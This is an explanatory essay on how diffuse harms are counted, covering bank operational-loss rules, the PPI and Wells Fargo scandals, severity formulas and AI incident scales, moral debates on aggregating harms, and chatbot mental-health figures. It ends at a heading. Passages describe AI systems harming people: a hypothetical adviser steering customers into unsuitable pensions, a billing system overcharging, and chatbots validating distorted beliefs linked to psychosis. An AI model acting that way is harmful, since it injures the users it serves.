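AI companies and hospitals learn of many small harms only when somebody complains, but banks have to record what their own errors cost them even if nobody does. An operational loss is money that a bank loses through mistakes, failed systems, fraud, disasters or lawsuits, rather than through loans that borrowers don't repay. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for banks. Its *Minimum capital requirements for operational risk* includes fines and legal settlements in the definition but excludes damage to a bank's reputation.

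Supervisors want the records because a bank needs enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, to survive its own mistakes. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, chapter OPE25 of its standards, requires banks to collect ten years of loss data if their business indicator, a measure of size based on income and expenses, exceeds 1 billion euros. The European Union (2024) adopted its own version in CRR3, a revision of its law on bank capital. The EU requirement starts at 750 million euros, although supervisors can exempt banks up to 1 billion.

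A ten-year loss record is useful because the largest operational losses are rare. Suppose a bank loses 40 million euros a year to routine errors and pays one settlement of 500 million in a decade. Its average loss over the decade is 90 million euros a year, but its average over most two-year periods would be 40 million.

### What counts as one loss

Under the Basel rules, a bank doesn't have to collect data on loss events smaller than 20,000 euros. A national supervisor may raise this floor to 100,000 euros when larger banks calculate their average losses. EU banks calculate their annual loss with the 20,000 euro floor for the main figure and the 100,000 euro floor for a second one.

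Both floors apply to the loss from an event, so the result depends on what the bank treats as one event. Suppose a software fault makes a bank overcharge 5,000 customers by 30 euros each in 2026, and the bank refunds them in 2027. The refunds cost it 150,000 euros, which it could enter in several ways:

| Entries in the loss data | Size of each | Counted with a €20,000 floor | Counted with a €100,000 floor |
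|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000, one per refund | €30 | €0 | €0 |
| 25, one per branch | €6,000 | €0 | €0 |
| 5, one per region | €30,000 | €150,000 | €0 |
| 1, for the software fault | €150,000 | €150,000 | €150,000 |

The last row gives the sensible reading. Basel requires banks to have a policy on "grouped losses", and both Basel and CRR3 refer to losses from "a common operational risk event" or from related events over time. Neither has a six-month limit like the one DORA sets for linking IT incidents, so a bank can link errors that are years apart.

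But neither text defines when two errors are related. The bank writes the policy, and its staff decide whether errors at 25 branches were separate problems or a single one. Banks also only have to describe the causes of a loss in proportion to its size, which makes that decision harder to get right. A bank can't easily link 5,000 refunds if nobody recorded why it made each one.

CRR3 is clearer about a single event that costs money over several years. The bank compares the total with the floor, so an event that costs 12,000 euros in 2026 and another 12,000 in 2027 counts, although neither year's loss would count alone. The bank then records each amount in the figures for the year it belongs to.

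The floor also applies to net losses, after the bank subtracts any money recovered from insurers or others. If an insurer paid 135,000 euros towards the 5,000 refunds, the net loss would be 15,000 euros and the event would be left out of the calculation, even though the fault and the number of customers hadn't changed. The bank can subtract the money only after the insurer has paid.

#### Sorting losses by type

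EU banks must also put each event into one of 26 categories, listed in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 23 September 2026 as Regulation 2026/1167, according to A&O Shearman's *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026).

Loss categories could help supervisors see that many small losses have something in common. One category covers mis-selling, and another covers errors in a model's design, with a note that errors caused by an AI component could belong there. But a bank could also classify an AI fault as incorrect use of a model, a system failure or a processing error, depending on how it sees the fault. Banks must then give each event every label that applies from a list of 15, such as "model risk" or "third-party risk",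 but none of the labels is for AI. A supervisor who wanted to know how much AI errors cost banks would have to read the event descriptions.

### Three dates for a late loss

Banks record three dates for each event: when it happened or began (the occurrence date), when the bank became aware of it (the discovery date), and when the loss, or money set aside for it, appeared in the accounts (the accounting date). The occurrence date is required only where available. For capital purposes, a loss counts in the year of its accounting date.

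For lawsuits, the accounting date is the day the bank creates a legal reserve, or provision, for the loss it thinks probable, even if the court hasn't ruled. If the final bill is higher, the bank adds only the difference. In the Basel Committee's example, a bank that sets aside 1 million euros in 2018 and settles for 1.2 million in 2019 records 1 million in 2018 and 200,000 in 2019.

Suppose a bank's automated adviser steers customers into unsuitable pensions in 2027. The bank discovers the fault in 2031. In 2033 it decides that it will probably lose a lawsuit and sets aside 60 million euros, and in 2035 it settles for 75 million.

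| Year | What happens | Loss recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Occurrence | None |
| 2031 | Discovery | None |
| 2033 | The bank creates a reserve | €60 million |
| 2035 | Settlement | €15 million |

The rules keep a lasting record of late harm because the ten-year window starts from the accounting date. The 60 million euros would affect the average until 2042, fifteen years after the advice. But the rules provide little warning, since the data contains no loss for the first six years. If Article 73 of the AI Act applied to the adviser, its reporting period would start when the provider became aware of a serious incident, which could be two years before the reserve.

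The three dates are still worth copying. A supervisor who has all three for many events can work out how long each type of harm usually takes to reach the accounts, and so how much has probably yet to be recorded.

Banks can sometimes have old losses removed from their loss data. Under CRR3, a supervisor can let a bank exclude an exceptional event if its cause won't occur again, the loss is at least 10% of the bank's average annual loss, and the event has been in the data for at least a year. The Basel Committee expects exclusions to be rare. To exclude a settled lawsuit, a bank would have to show that it has no similar legal exposure left.

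### Near misses and losses under the floor

Near misses don't enter the capital calculation, because there is no loss to add. The Commission's regulation also excludes losses that the bank fully recovers within five working days. If a payment system sends 2 million euros to the wrong company and the money comes back on the fourth day, the loss doesn't appear in the loss data. If the same fault occurs and the money comes back on the eighth day, the bank records a gross loss of 2 million euros and a recovery of the same amount.

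The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed rules for EU banks, wants banks to keep fuller internal records of operational incidents. Under its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on operational risk management framework* (2026), banks with a business indicator of at least 750 million euros would record incidents and near misses that cost nothing. They would also record losses below 20,000 euros "where relevant", meaning when a loss is part of a pattern or points to a weakness in how the bank manages risk. The EBA reasons that small losses can together indicate recurring faults.

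This is close to what AI incident rules lack, but it has some gaps:

- Each bank would write its own criteria for relevance, and one of the consultation questions is whether the EBA should develop the concept further.
- A bank has to notice a pattern before it knows that the losses in it are relevant, so it would need at least a rough record of all its small losses.
- The draft is inconsistent about smaller banks. The summary lists near misses only for larger ones, but the legal text includes them for both.

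The consultation is open until 31 December 2026, so all of this could change.

Banks now report mostly totals to supervisors, split by type of loss and line of business. Under a separate EBA proposal, *Revisions to the ITS on supervisory reporting* (2026), they would report each loss event above the floor individually, twice a year, starting with figures for the end of 2027. The EBA expects this to be simpler for banks because they already keep the events in a database. It would also let supervisors notice if, for example, ten banks suffered similar losses from the same supplier's software in the same month. Supervisors would still not see events below the floor, such as a loss of 15,000 euros at each of those banks.

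### How losses affect capital

Under the full Basel formula, a bank's past losses change how much capital it needs. The calculation has four steps.

1. The bank works out its business indicator. Suppose it is 5 billion euros.
2. It multiplies the first billion by 12%, the part between 1 and 30 billion by 15%, and anything above that by 18%. The result is the business indicator component (BIC). Here it is 120 million plus 600 million, or 720 million euros.
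3. It multiplies its average annual operational loss over ten years by 15. The result is the loss component (LC). If the average is 96 million euros, the LC is 1.44 billion.
4. It calculates the internal loss multiplier (ILM) and multiplies the BIC by it.

The formula for the multiplier is:

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. The ratio LC/BIC is 2, and 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74. Adding e − 1, about 1.72, gives 3.46, whose logarithm is about 1.24. The bank therefore needs 1.24 times 720 million, or about 894 million euros of capital.

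| Average annual loss | LC/BIC | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 0 | 0.54 | €390 million |
| €24 million | 0.5 | 0.83 | €597 million |
| €48 million | 1 | 1.00 | €720 million |
| €96 million | 2 | 1.24 | €894 million |
| €192 million | 4 | 1.56 | €1,122 million |

The multiplier rises more slowly than the losses. A bank that doubles its average loss from 48 to 96 million euros needs only 24% more capital.

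A single group of small refunds has little effect on a bank's capital requirement. If the bank in the middle row enters the 5,000 refunds as one event of 150,000 euros, its ten-year average rises by 15,000 euros and its loss component by 225,000, so it needs about 66,000 euros more capital on top of 720 million. The bank therefore has little reason to split up this one event, but it would have a reason to adopt a grouping policy that kept thousands of such events below the floor.

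#### Where regulators have switched the multiplier off

Basel lets national supervisors set the multiplier to 1 for all their banks, so that past losses don't affect this capital requirement. The EU has done so. The UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), proposed the same in *Implementation of the Basel 3.1 standards* (2022), and *Operational Risk*, by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, reports that the PRA has since decided to do it. The *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association through which banks share loss data, lists Australia as leaving out loss history and Canada as including it.

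The multiplier became disputed in the US after regulators proposed it in July 2023. The trade article *Does Basel's op risk internal loss multiplier add up?* quotes Travis Hill, then vice-chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, who suspected that the proposal "overstates our ability to understand and predict operational risk". His doubt is reasonable, because a lawsuit over something a bank did nine years ago may not help predict next year's errors.

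When the multiplier is switched off, a bank has less to gain from splitting or hiding losses, but also less to gain from reducing them. It still has to collect the data, and under Basel the larger banks must publish their total losses for each of the ten years even if the multiplier is 1. Readers can't tell from an annual total whether the money went on one fraud or on a million overcharges.

### The bank's loss and the customer's loss

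All these rules count what the bank loses. For diffuse harm, that can be very different from what its customers lose. Suppose the AI billing system that overcharges 2 million customers by 4 euros each belongs to a bank. The customers are 8 million euros worse off, but the bank's records depend on what happens next:

| What happens to the €8 million | Operational loss in the bank's data |
|---|---|
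| Nobody notices and the bank keeps the money | None |
| The bank refunds it in the same financial year | None |
| The bank refunds it the following year and groups the refunds | €8 million |
| The bank refunds it the following year and enters each refund separately | None above the floor |
| The bank had outsourced the billing, and the supplier pays the refunds | None |

The second row follows from the Basel Committee's published answer to a question about overbilling. If the refund comes in the same accounting period, the bank's accounts were never wrong, so there is no operational loss. If it comes in a later period, it counts as a "timing loss". A bank may therefore record nothing for a fault it finds and repairs in November, but an 8-million-euro event if it repairs the same fault in January.

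The first row is the most serious problem because harm that nobody has noticed appears in the accounts as income. The overcharge might even slightly raise the bank's capital requirement, but only because the business indicator includes income, which makes the bank look bigger.

The last row matters for AI because many banks buy their AI systems from other companies. If the supplier compensates the customers directly, the bank has no loss to record, and the supplier is usually not a bank, so it has no such data set.

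### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) was meant to cover a borrower's loan repayments if they fell ill or lost their job. UK banks sold it widely to people who could never have claimed, such as the self-employed, and to some who didn't know they had bought it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority estimated that firms sold up to 64 million policies, mostly between 1990 and 2010. From 2011, firms paid more than 38 billion pounds in redress, or about 600 pounds per policy sold, although many buyers never claimed redress.

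Hardly any payment would have reached 20,000 euros, so almost the whole PPI scandal would be missing from the loss data if banks entered each payment separately. Grouped by cause, the payments were one of the largest operational losses in banking history. Grouping them was easy by then, because regulators, courts and newspapers all treated PPI as one problem.

Banks recorded their losses from payment protection insurance (PPI) late. Citizens Advice, a charity, formally complained about PPI to the competition authorities in 2005, and the financial regulator began fining firms the next year. The banks challenged the regulator's rules on handling PPI complaints in court and lost in April 2011. In May, Lloyds, the biggest seller, set aside 3.2 billion pounds. For a policy sold in 1995, the accounting date was therefore about sixteen years after the date of occurrence.

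The first estimate was also much too low. Lloyds kept adding to its provision until 2019, when the total was nearly 22 billion pounds, about seven times the original figure. A severity class based on the 2011 provision of 3.2 billion pounds would have greatly understated the loss, though any sensible scale would already have put that amount in its top class.

The current Basel rules did not exist then, but we can roughly estimate their effect. While the banks were still selling PPI, the sales would have added little or nothing to the loss component. The banks' capital requirements would have risen slightly as they sold more policies, because commission from selling insurance counts towards the business indicator. After 2011 the provisions would have entered the ten-year average, and by 2020, a decade after Lloyds stopped selling PPI, they would have added about £33 billion to its loss component.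 This would not have affected Lloyds' capital requirement, because the UK sets the multiplier to 1.

The EBA's draft might have helped somewhat earlier. Well before 2011, banks were compensating some customers who complained, and those small payments would have formed a pattern. But someone at the bank would have had to recognise the pattern while the banks were arguing that most of their sales had been proper.

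### Wells Fargo

Many staff at the US bank Wells Fargo met demanding sales targets by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In September 2016, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau acted against the bank, citing the bank's own analysis that staff might have opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for 565,000 credit cards without permission between 2011 and 2015. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts had incurred fees totalling roughly $2 million, an average of $24 each, and about 14,000 of the cards had incurred $403,000, an average of $29 each. The other 95% of the accounts and cards had incurred no fees. Wells Fargo later raised its estimate to 3.5 million accounts, of which about 190,000 had incurred fees.

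Unlike the PPI payments, these sums stay small even after grouping. If the bank had refunded all 2.4 million dollars in 2015 and recorded it as one event, that event would have passed both floors. But Wells Fargo earned almost 23 billion dollars in profit that year, so the refunds would have cost it less than one hour's profit. No threshold based on the bank's loss would have classed them as grave.

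The large losses were penalties and settlements paid to the authorities. Wells Fargo paid 185 million dollars in penalties in 2016, which it had already set aside in its accounts for the second quarter of that year. In 2020 it agreed to pay another 3 billion dollars to settle with the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It had set aside 1.6 billion dollars for the sales scandal in its accounts for the third quarter of 2019. According to the Department of Justice, the misconduct began in 2002, so the bank recorded its main losses 14 to 17 years later.

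In the meantime, the *Los Angeles Times* reported on the sales pressure in 2013, the city of Los Angeles sued in 2015, and the bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for improper sales. None of these events was an operational loss of any size when it happened. Counting dismissals or unauthorised accounts would have given a much earlier warning than measuring losses in dollars.

The amounts also show that a bank's loss is only loosely related to the harm. PPI redress went mostly to the customers, so the total is at least a rough measure of what they had lost. At Wells Fargo, the penalties were hundreds of times larger than the fees because the authorities were punishing the fraud itself. If the authorities had never acted, the bank would have recorded almost no loss for the same number of unwanted accounts.

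Wells Fargo's legal department made a mistake similar to the one built into the loss data. A 2017 investigation by the bank's independent directors found that the department had focused on measurable costs, such as fines and compensation. Because the lawyers expected those costs to be modest, they did not recognise that the problem was systemic.

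## How should the number of people and the harm to each be combined?

Bank rules measure harm in money, so 5,000 refunds of 30 euros add up to 150,000 euros. Anxiety, injury and discrimination have no such unit. To compare an AI fault that slightly upsets a million people with one that kills one person, a regulator needs a formula that combines breadth (how many people the fault harms) with depth (how much it harms each person).

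### Five formulas

Call the harm to person i "hᵢ" and the severity of the whole incident "S".

- **Worst case:** S = max(hᵢ), the harm to whoever suffers most. Drug regulators do roughly this when one hospital admission makes a case serious.
- **Headcount:** S = the number of people with hᵢ > 0. The 500-person rule for US medical records works this way.
- **Sum:** S = Σhᵢ. California's SB 53 adds up property damage like this, within a single incident.
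- **Sum above a floor:** S = Σhᵢ, leaving out everybody with hᵢ < f. Banks do something similar when they ignore loss events under 20,000 euros.
- **Highest score:** S = max(D, B), where D is a score for depth and B a score for breadth. DORA uses a stricter variant, in which an incident usually has to cross two of six thresholds.

### A day of distress compared with one death

Health economists often measure harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is one lost year of healthy life. A death counts as the number of years the person would otherwise have lived. An illness counts as its duration in years multiplied by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (equivalent to death).

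Suppose an AI fault causes a million people one day of mild distress, with an assumed weight of 0.03. Each person loses 0.03 of a day, or about 43 minutes, of healthy life. The total loss is 1,000,000 × 0.03 ÷ 365, or about 82 years. Another fault kills one person who would have lived 40 more years, so the loss is 40 years.

To apply the other formulas, we assume a floor of 0.01 years of healthy life, or between three and four days. We also assume that D runs from 1 for brief discomfort to 5 for death, and that B is 1 for up to 10 people, 4 for 100,000 to 10 million, and 5 for more than 10 million.

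| Formula | Distress, 1 million people | One death | Which ranks higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.00008 years | 40 years | Death |
| Headcount | 1,000,000 people | 1 person | Distress |
| Sum | 82 years | 40 years | Distress |
| Sum above a floor | 0 years | 40 years | Death |
| Highest score | 4 | 5 | Death |

Each formula also has the weakness of rating very different harms the same. The worst-case rule gives a million deaths the same severity as one. The headcount rule rates distress for a million people the same as a million deaths. The highest score has a ceiling, so a day of distress for 20 million people, one death, and 20 million deaths all get the same severity.

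The sum depends heavily on the weight given to mild distress. With a weight of 0.01, the total would be 27 years and the death would rank higher. The ranking changes at a weight of about 0.015, and nobody can measure the badness of a mildly unpleasant day that precisely.

The floor makes the total jump. If the distress lasted 121 days, each person would lose slightly less than 0.01 years and the total would still be zero. At 122 days, the total would be about 10,000 years. A designer could soften this jump by letting the weight of a harm fall gradually to zero as the harm gets smaller, but the rule would be more complicated.

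### Severity scales for AI incidents

People who rate real AI incidents mostly use descriptive levels instead of life-years. Many of the scales derive from work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) divided harm into tangible kinds, such as injury and financial loss, and intangible kinds, such as discrimination and rights violations, but left severity and spread to future work.

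An earlier CSET scale in the AI Incident Database ran from "negligible" to "critical". A few deaths or grave injuries made an incident "severe" and many made it "critical", so the number of people harmed affected the rating at the top of the scale. "Negligible" meant a minor, easily remedied inconvenience or expense. An annotator who considered one customer at a time would rate the 4-euro overcharge "negligible", however many customers paid it.

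The most detailed current scale is probably the one in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to rate entries in the AI Incident Database. It has five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. It originally had ten types of harm, and the tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. MIT FutureTech, a research group, published a version of the ten-type scale for a survey of experts on AI risks. Whether a level rises with the number of people depends on the type of harm:

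| Type of harm | What raises the level |
|---|---|
| Physical | Injury without deaths is Level 2; 1 to 99 casualties is Level 3; mass casualties up to 1 million is Level 4; more than 1 million deaths is Level 5 |
| Financial and property | Total money: Level 2 from $10,000, Level 3 from $1 million, Level 4 from $100 million |
| Privacy | People affected: Level 2 up to 1,000, Level 3 up to 1 million, Level 4 above that |
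| Rights | Partly people: thousands at Levels 2 and 3, up to millions at Level 4 |
| Infrastructure | Mainly the size of the area affected |
| Discrimination and environment | Mainly how systematic or lasting the harm is, with no headcount |

The scale therefore uses several formulas. It adds up financial losses, counts the people affected by privacy harms, and counts people physically harmed only once the harm is severe enough. If "casualties" means deaths, ten million broken arms would stay at Level 2. The word usually includes the injured, but then one broken arm would fit both Level 2 and Level 3. The financial column also has a gap, since Level 4 ends at 10 billion dollars and Level 5 begins at 100 billion.

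On this scale, the overcharging of 2 million customers rates high for a diffuse harm, at Level 3, because the losses total 8 million euros. But if 300 companies each caused an equal share of the loss and a rater treated them separately, each would have caused about 27,000 euros of harm, which is only Level 2.

MIT FutureTech told its experts to rate an incident with several types of harm by the highest level any one type reached. Under this highest-score formula, harms of different types never add up. That is why the Grok images and the psychological harm from chatbots stayed at Level 3 when Gomez and colleagues tested the quantified descriptions.

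#### How far do raters agree?

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reported a small trial in which two experts independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Larger disagreements lower the score more. By convention, 0.31 is only "fair". Most incidents do no harm of most types, which can lower kappa even when two raters mostly give the same answer, so the figure may understate how well the experts agreed.

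Several language models matched or beat this level of agreement when compared with the experts' agreed ratings. That is encouraging for a scale that has to cover thousands of incidents, but the level they had to match was low. Mylius (2025) estimated in an earlier check, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents. Two levels is the difference between a $900,000 loss and a $100 million one. Disagreement was more common for unquantified harms, which include much of the diffuse harm that thresholds already miss.

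Hoffmann and Frase found the same problem with a football match in Scotland. An AI camera that was supposed to follow the ball kept following a referee's bald head, and viewers missed the game. Annotators could see this as an inconvenience or as emotional distress to the referee and the fans. The total harm over thousands of viewers would be zero if they saw it as an inconvenience and possibly substantial if they saw it as emotional distress.

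### What rankings of severity can support

Levels are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but no fixed distances between them. Level 4 is worse than Level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so two Level 2 incidents don't necessarily add up to a Level 4. The sum formula needs fixed distances, so it can't be used with levels.

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) introduces an index, AIH, for comparing types of harm when the distances between severity levels are unknown. AIH uses only the order of the levels and measures how strongly a type of harm is concentrated on that scale. Political and physical harms scored highest on incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository.

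Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, then applied AIH to 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker. Each incident was rated for direct, indirect and inferred harm of ten types, giving 44,940 ratings. For direct harm, malicious content scored highest, at 0.359, and physical harm came seventh. The two databases cover different incidents and use different categories, so neither ranking is necessarily wrong, but a regulator could not treat either as true of AI in general.

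Giudici and colleagues also calculated an index that combines the three kinds of rating, and the order nearly reversed. Environmental harm came first, at 0.461, and malicious content last, at 0.359. The researchers suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination when people decide what to fix first. This seems to misread the index, which measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the five levels. A category scores high if nearly all its incidents are at one level, even the lowest. If all 1,498 incidents were rated 1 on all three counts, the formula would give 0.462, almost exactly the environmental score. The tracker also assigns Level 1 to incidents with no reported harm of a given type, so environmental harm probably came first because AI incidents in the database rarely harm the environment.

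Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't by itself indicate greater severity, more frequent harm or more people affected. Ordinal ratings can support simpler statements, such as that 10 of the 1,498 incidents were rated Level 5 for direct financial harm and 1,166 were rated Level 1. But they can't establish the total amount of harm, which a threshold for diffuse harm needs.

### Can many small harms outweigh a grave one?

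Whether to use a floor is partly a moral question, and philosophers have argued about it for decades.

#### Parfit on harms nobody can feel

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. The victims start the day in mild pain. Each torturer presses a button that moves every victim a thousandth of the way to agony. By evening all the victims are in agony, but no torturer has made any of them feel noticeably worse.

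Parfit called it a mistake to ignore imperceptible harms. If they count, each torturer in his example has added a thousandth of an agony to each of a thousand people, as much in total as torturing one person alone. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raised the same question about the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which may have slightly harmed many people who felt nothing.

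As part of the explanation, Parfit originally argued that people must sometimes consider the effects of what they do together. In a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, he wrote that this was a mistake and that people never need to consider those effects.

Parfit's torturers example is a reason for a threshold not to require that victims notice the harm, and so not to rely only on complaints. His original position also supports adding up the contributions of several companies. On his later position, each company would answer for its own effects on everyone it harmed.

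#### Norcross on headaches

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argued that enough mild headaches can be worse than one death. He reasoned that enough headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on through increasingly severe injuries, until enough mutilations are worse than one death. If "worse than" carries over from each step to the next, some number of headaches is worse than a death.

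Someone who rejects the conclusion can respond in two main ways. They can reject a step in the argument, for example by holding that one death is worse than any number of mutilations. Norcross asks whether anyone could believe this if everyone in the universe were mutilated. Or they can deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C. This can leave a decision-maker with three options, each worse than one of the others.

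*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) gives a second argument, based on risk. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death, since that risk would kill about five of them. It also seems better to run such a risk than to have a day-long headache, and people take comparable risks when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. It follows that one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

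Norcross also compares the headaches with speed limits, arguing that if it is sometimes right to raise a limit, then convenience for many people can outweigh a few deaths. Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replied that the main step-by-step argument rests on a false assumption and that the comparison with speed limits is dubious. Speed limits also differ from overcharges, because drivers share both the risk and the convenience, whereas customers gain nothing from an overcharge.

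If Norcross is right, a threshold should use the plain sum of harm across people, with no minimum harm per person. On the assumptions above, a day of mild distress for about 487,000 people would be as severe as the death at mid-life.

#### Kamm and Voorhoeve on comparable harms

Frances Kamm holds that some losses are too small to consider when somebody else has much more at stake. Alex Voorhoeve developed a similar view into a procedure called Aggregate Relevant Claims (*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, 2015). A person's claim to help counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker then adds up the claims that count.

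Whether a smaller harm is serious enough to count against a larger one depends on whether the person facing it could permissibly put their own need first. Someone may spend their own money to avoid becoming paraplegic even if it could have saved a stranger's life, but they may not do so to avoid a headache. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

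In a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and academics, about 64% gave this pair of answers and about 5% thought that enough headaches could outweigh a death. Voorhoeve, who says the sample was unrepresentative, also cites public outrage in Oregon in 1990, when officials ranked capping teeth above treating life-threatening appendicitis because capping was more cost-effective.

Under this view, the choice between two harms can depend on what other harms could be prevented, which is a problem for a threshold. Suppose officials can prevent either 1,000 cases of paraplegia or a billion lost fingers, and they choose to prevent the lost fingers. They then learn that they could save one dying person instead. If a lost finger is too slight to count beside a death, they must switch to preventing paraplegia, although nobody chose to save the dying person. Voorhoeve defends this by comparing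 it with a promise, which can rule out one option without forcing somebody to choose the promised one. That may be acceptable for deciding which case an office handles first, but a legal duty to report would need a fixed floor, because a company can't know what incidents other companies have had that day.

*On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) identifies another problem, which arises when groups contain people with different degrees of harm. Suppose group A has one dying person, group B has ten severely impaired people, and the ten together have priority. Suppose ten mildly impaired people are then added to each group. On one reading of the view, the ten added to group A count because they compete with severe impairment, but the ten added to group B don't because they compete with death. Tomlin argues that the other reading gives different results that are just as hard to accept. Mann (2026)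 defends the general view against several objections. AI incidents nearly always harm people to different degrees, so officials would regularly face mixed groups.

On this view, a threshold would sum only harms above a floor, which would probably exclude a day of mild distress but not a year of severe depression. The floor should apply to each person's harm, not to the average. Voorhoeve points out that a common cold occasionally becomes a life-threatening lung infection, so a health service may have good reason to treat colds. Similarly, if distress became serious illness for one in 10,000 of the million people, 100 of them would be above the floor.

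The dispute matters less for reporting than for setting priorities. The claims Voorhoeve discusses compete only when officials can't satisfy all of them, and receiving a report about a million slightly distressed people seldom stops a regulator from investigating a death. So someone who rejects Norcross's conclusion can still want regulators to receive that report.

### Children and people who are already ill

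The same event can do more harm to a child or somebody with a mental illness. One way to allow for this is to estimate hᵢ separately for each group, for instance by assuming that distress lasts a week for people with an anxiety disorder and a day for everyone else. Another is to multiply the harm by a weight wᵢ, so that S = Σwᵢhᵢ. Voorhoeve's procedure similarly treats a claim as stronger if the person is worse off to begin with.

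The two methods have different justifications, and a rule that uses both could count the same thing twice. If a child's distress is worse because it lasts longer, hᵢ already includes the longer duration. An additional weight needs a separate reason, such as that children can't agree to the risk or that society owes them more protection.

Weighting may also affect the result less than people expect. If 100,000 of the million distressed people were children and each counted three times, the total would rise from about 82 to 99 years. The worst individual harm would still be far less severe than a death, and the children's harm would still be under the floor. A lower headcount threshold for children would have more effect. For example, a rule could require a report at 1,000 children or 10,000 adults. The company would need to know its users' ages, though, and a similar rule for people who are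 ill would require it to collect or guess sensitive health data.

Existing scales mostly avoid weights. Hoffmann and Frase's version for the AI Incident Database records whether an incident involved a child, but this doesn't affect the assessment of harm. The MIT tracker's separate category for child sexual exploitation covers only one kind of harm to children.

### What a single scale hides

Every formula contains value judgements, and a single level makes them hard to see. In MIT FutureTech's version, a privacy breach that affects 2 million people is at Level 4, the same level as an event that kills 100,000. A loss of $2 million is at Level 3, the same level as an accident that kills 50. Mylius, who built the tracker's original tool, does not claim that levels are equivalent across types of harm, but telling experts to take the highest level still means comparing those types.

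DALYs also involve hidden value judgements. The death of an 80-year-old with ten years left counts for a quarter as much as the death in the example, which many people would find unfair. Discrimination has no obvious weight, because the victim may be healthy.

An official who must decide which case to open first will make these judgements even without a scale, perhaps differently each day. People can at least object to a published formula. The objection to scales is strongest when the scale replaces the underlying figures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also lets readers filter incidents by whether more than 1,000 or more than 1 million people were harmed or exposed to risk, so they can see breadth alongside severity. If a report gives "1 million people, one day, weight 0.03" rather than only "Level 3", a reader who thinks the weight should be 0.01 can redo the calculation.

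## When should harm that never stops count as an incident?

Breach notices, drug reports and bank loss records each record an event, such as a theft, a hospital admission or a refund. Psychological harm from chatbots seems to be ongoing, with no such event to mark its start, so a trigger designed for events would be met either all the time or never.

In the stress test by Gomez and colleagues, the ongoing harm always met the criteria for cross-border spread because it was already in many countries. The assessors judged it only once and escalated it. If they had judged it again a week later, they would have had to escalate it again even if nothing had changed, and officials would soon ignore an alert that came every week.

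Gomez and colleagues propose reporting abnormal changes in an ongoing harm rather than the fact that it exists. This requires someone to measure the harm regularly. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published one set of measurements.

### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of three problems in a given week. The last column of the table assumes 800 million weekly users, a figure from OpenAI's chief executive that Raicu cites in *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

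| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. Gomez and colleagues include suicidal ideation in the 0.07%, but OpenAI gives that figure only for psychosis and mania.

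To get these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had clinicians review its definitions, and looked for the signs in real conversations. It warns that detecting something this rare produces false positives. Suppose 500 of a million users are really in crisis, and the detection system finds 450 of them but wrongly flags 250 others. The company would report 700 cases, or 0.07%, and more than a third would be false. If an update raised the number of wrong flags to 350, the reported rate would rise to 0.08% although nobody's health had changed. OpenAI says its later measurements may not be comparable with these.

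OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer estimate. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) mentions more than a billion weekly users. If the share with signs of psychosis or mania were still 0.07%, that would be more than 700,000 people.

Clinical evidence on people chatbots may have harmed is only beginning to appear. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study of cases at one large medical centre, where 61% of the patients were having their first episode of psychosis. This suggests that chatbots that validate distorted beliefs may be most dangerous to people who are just becoming ill. But some of those patients would probably have become ill anyway, and one hospital's cases can't show how common the problem is among users.

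A company can also be unaware of ongoing harm on its own service. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* report reprinted in *Khaleej Times*, OpenAI's investigators were at first looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They were not yet looking for signs of self-harm or distress, so the company did not see how many troubling conversations there were.

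### Anthropic's study of Claude

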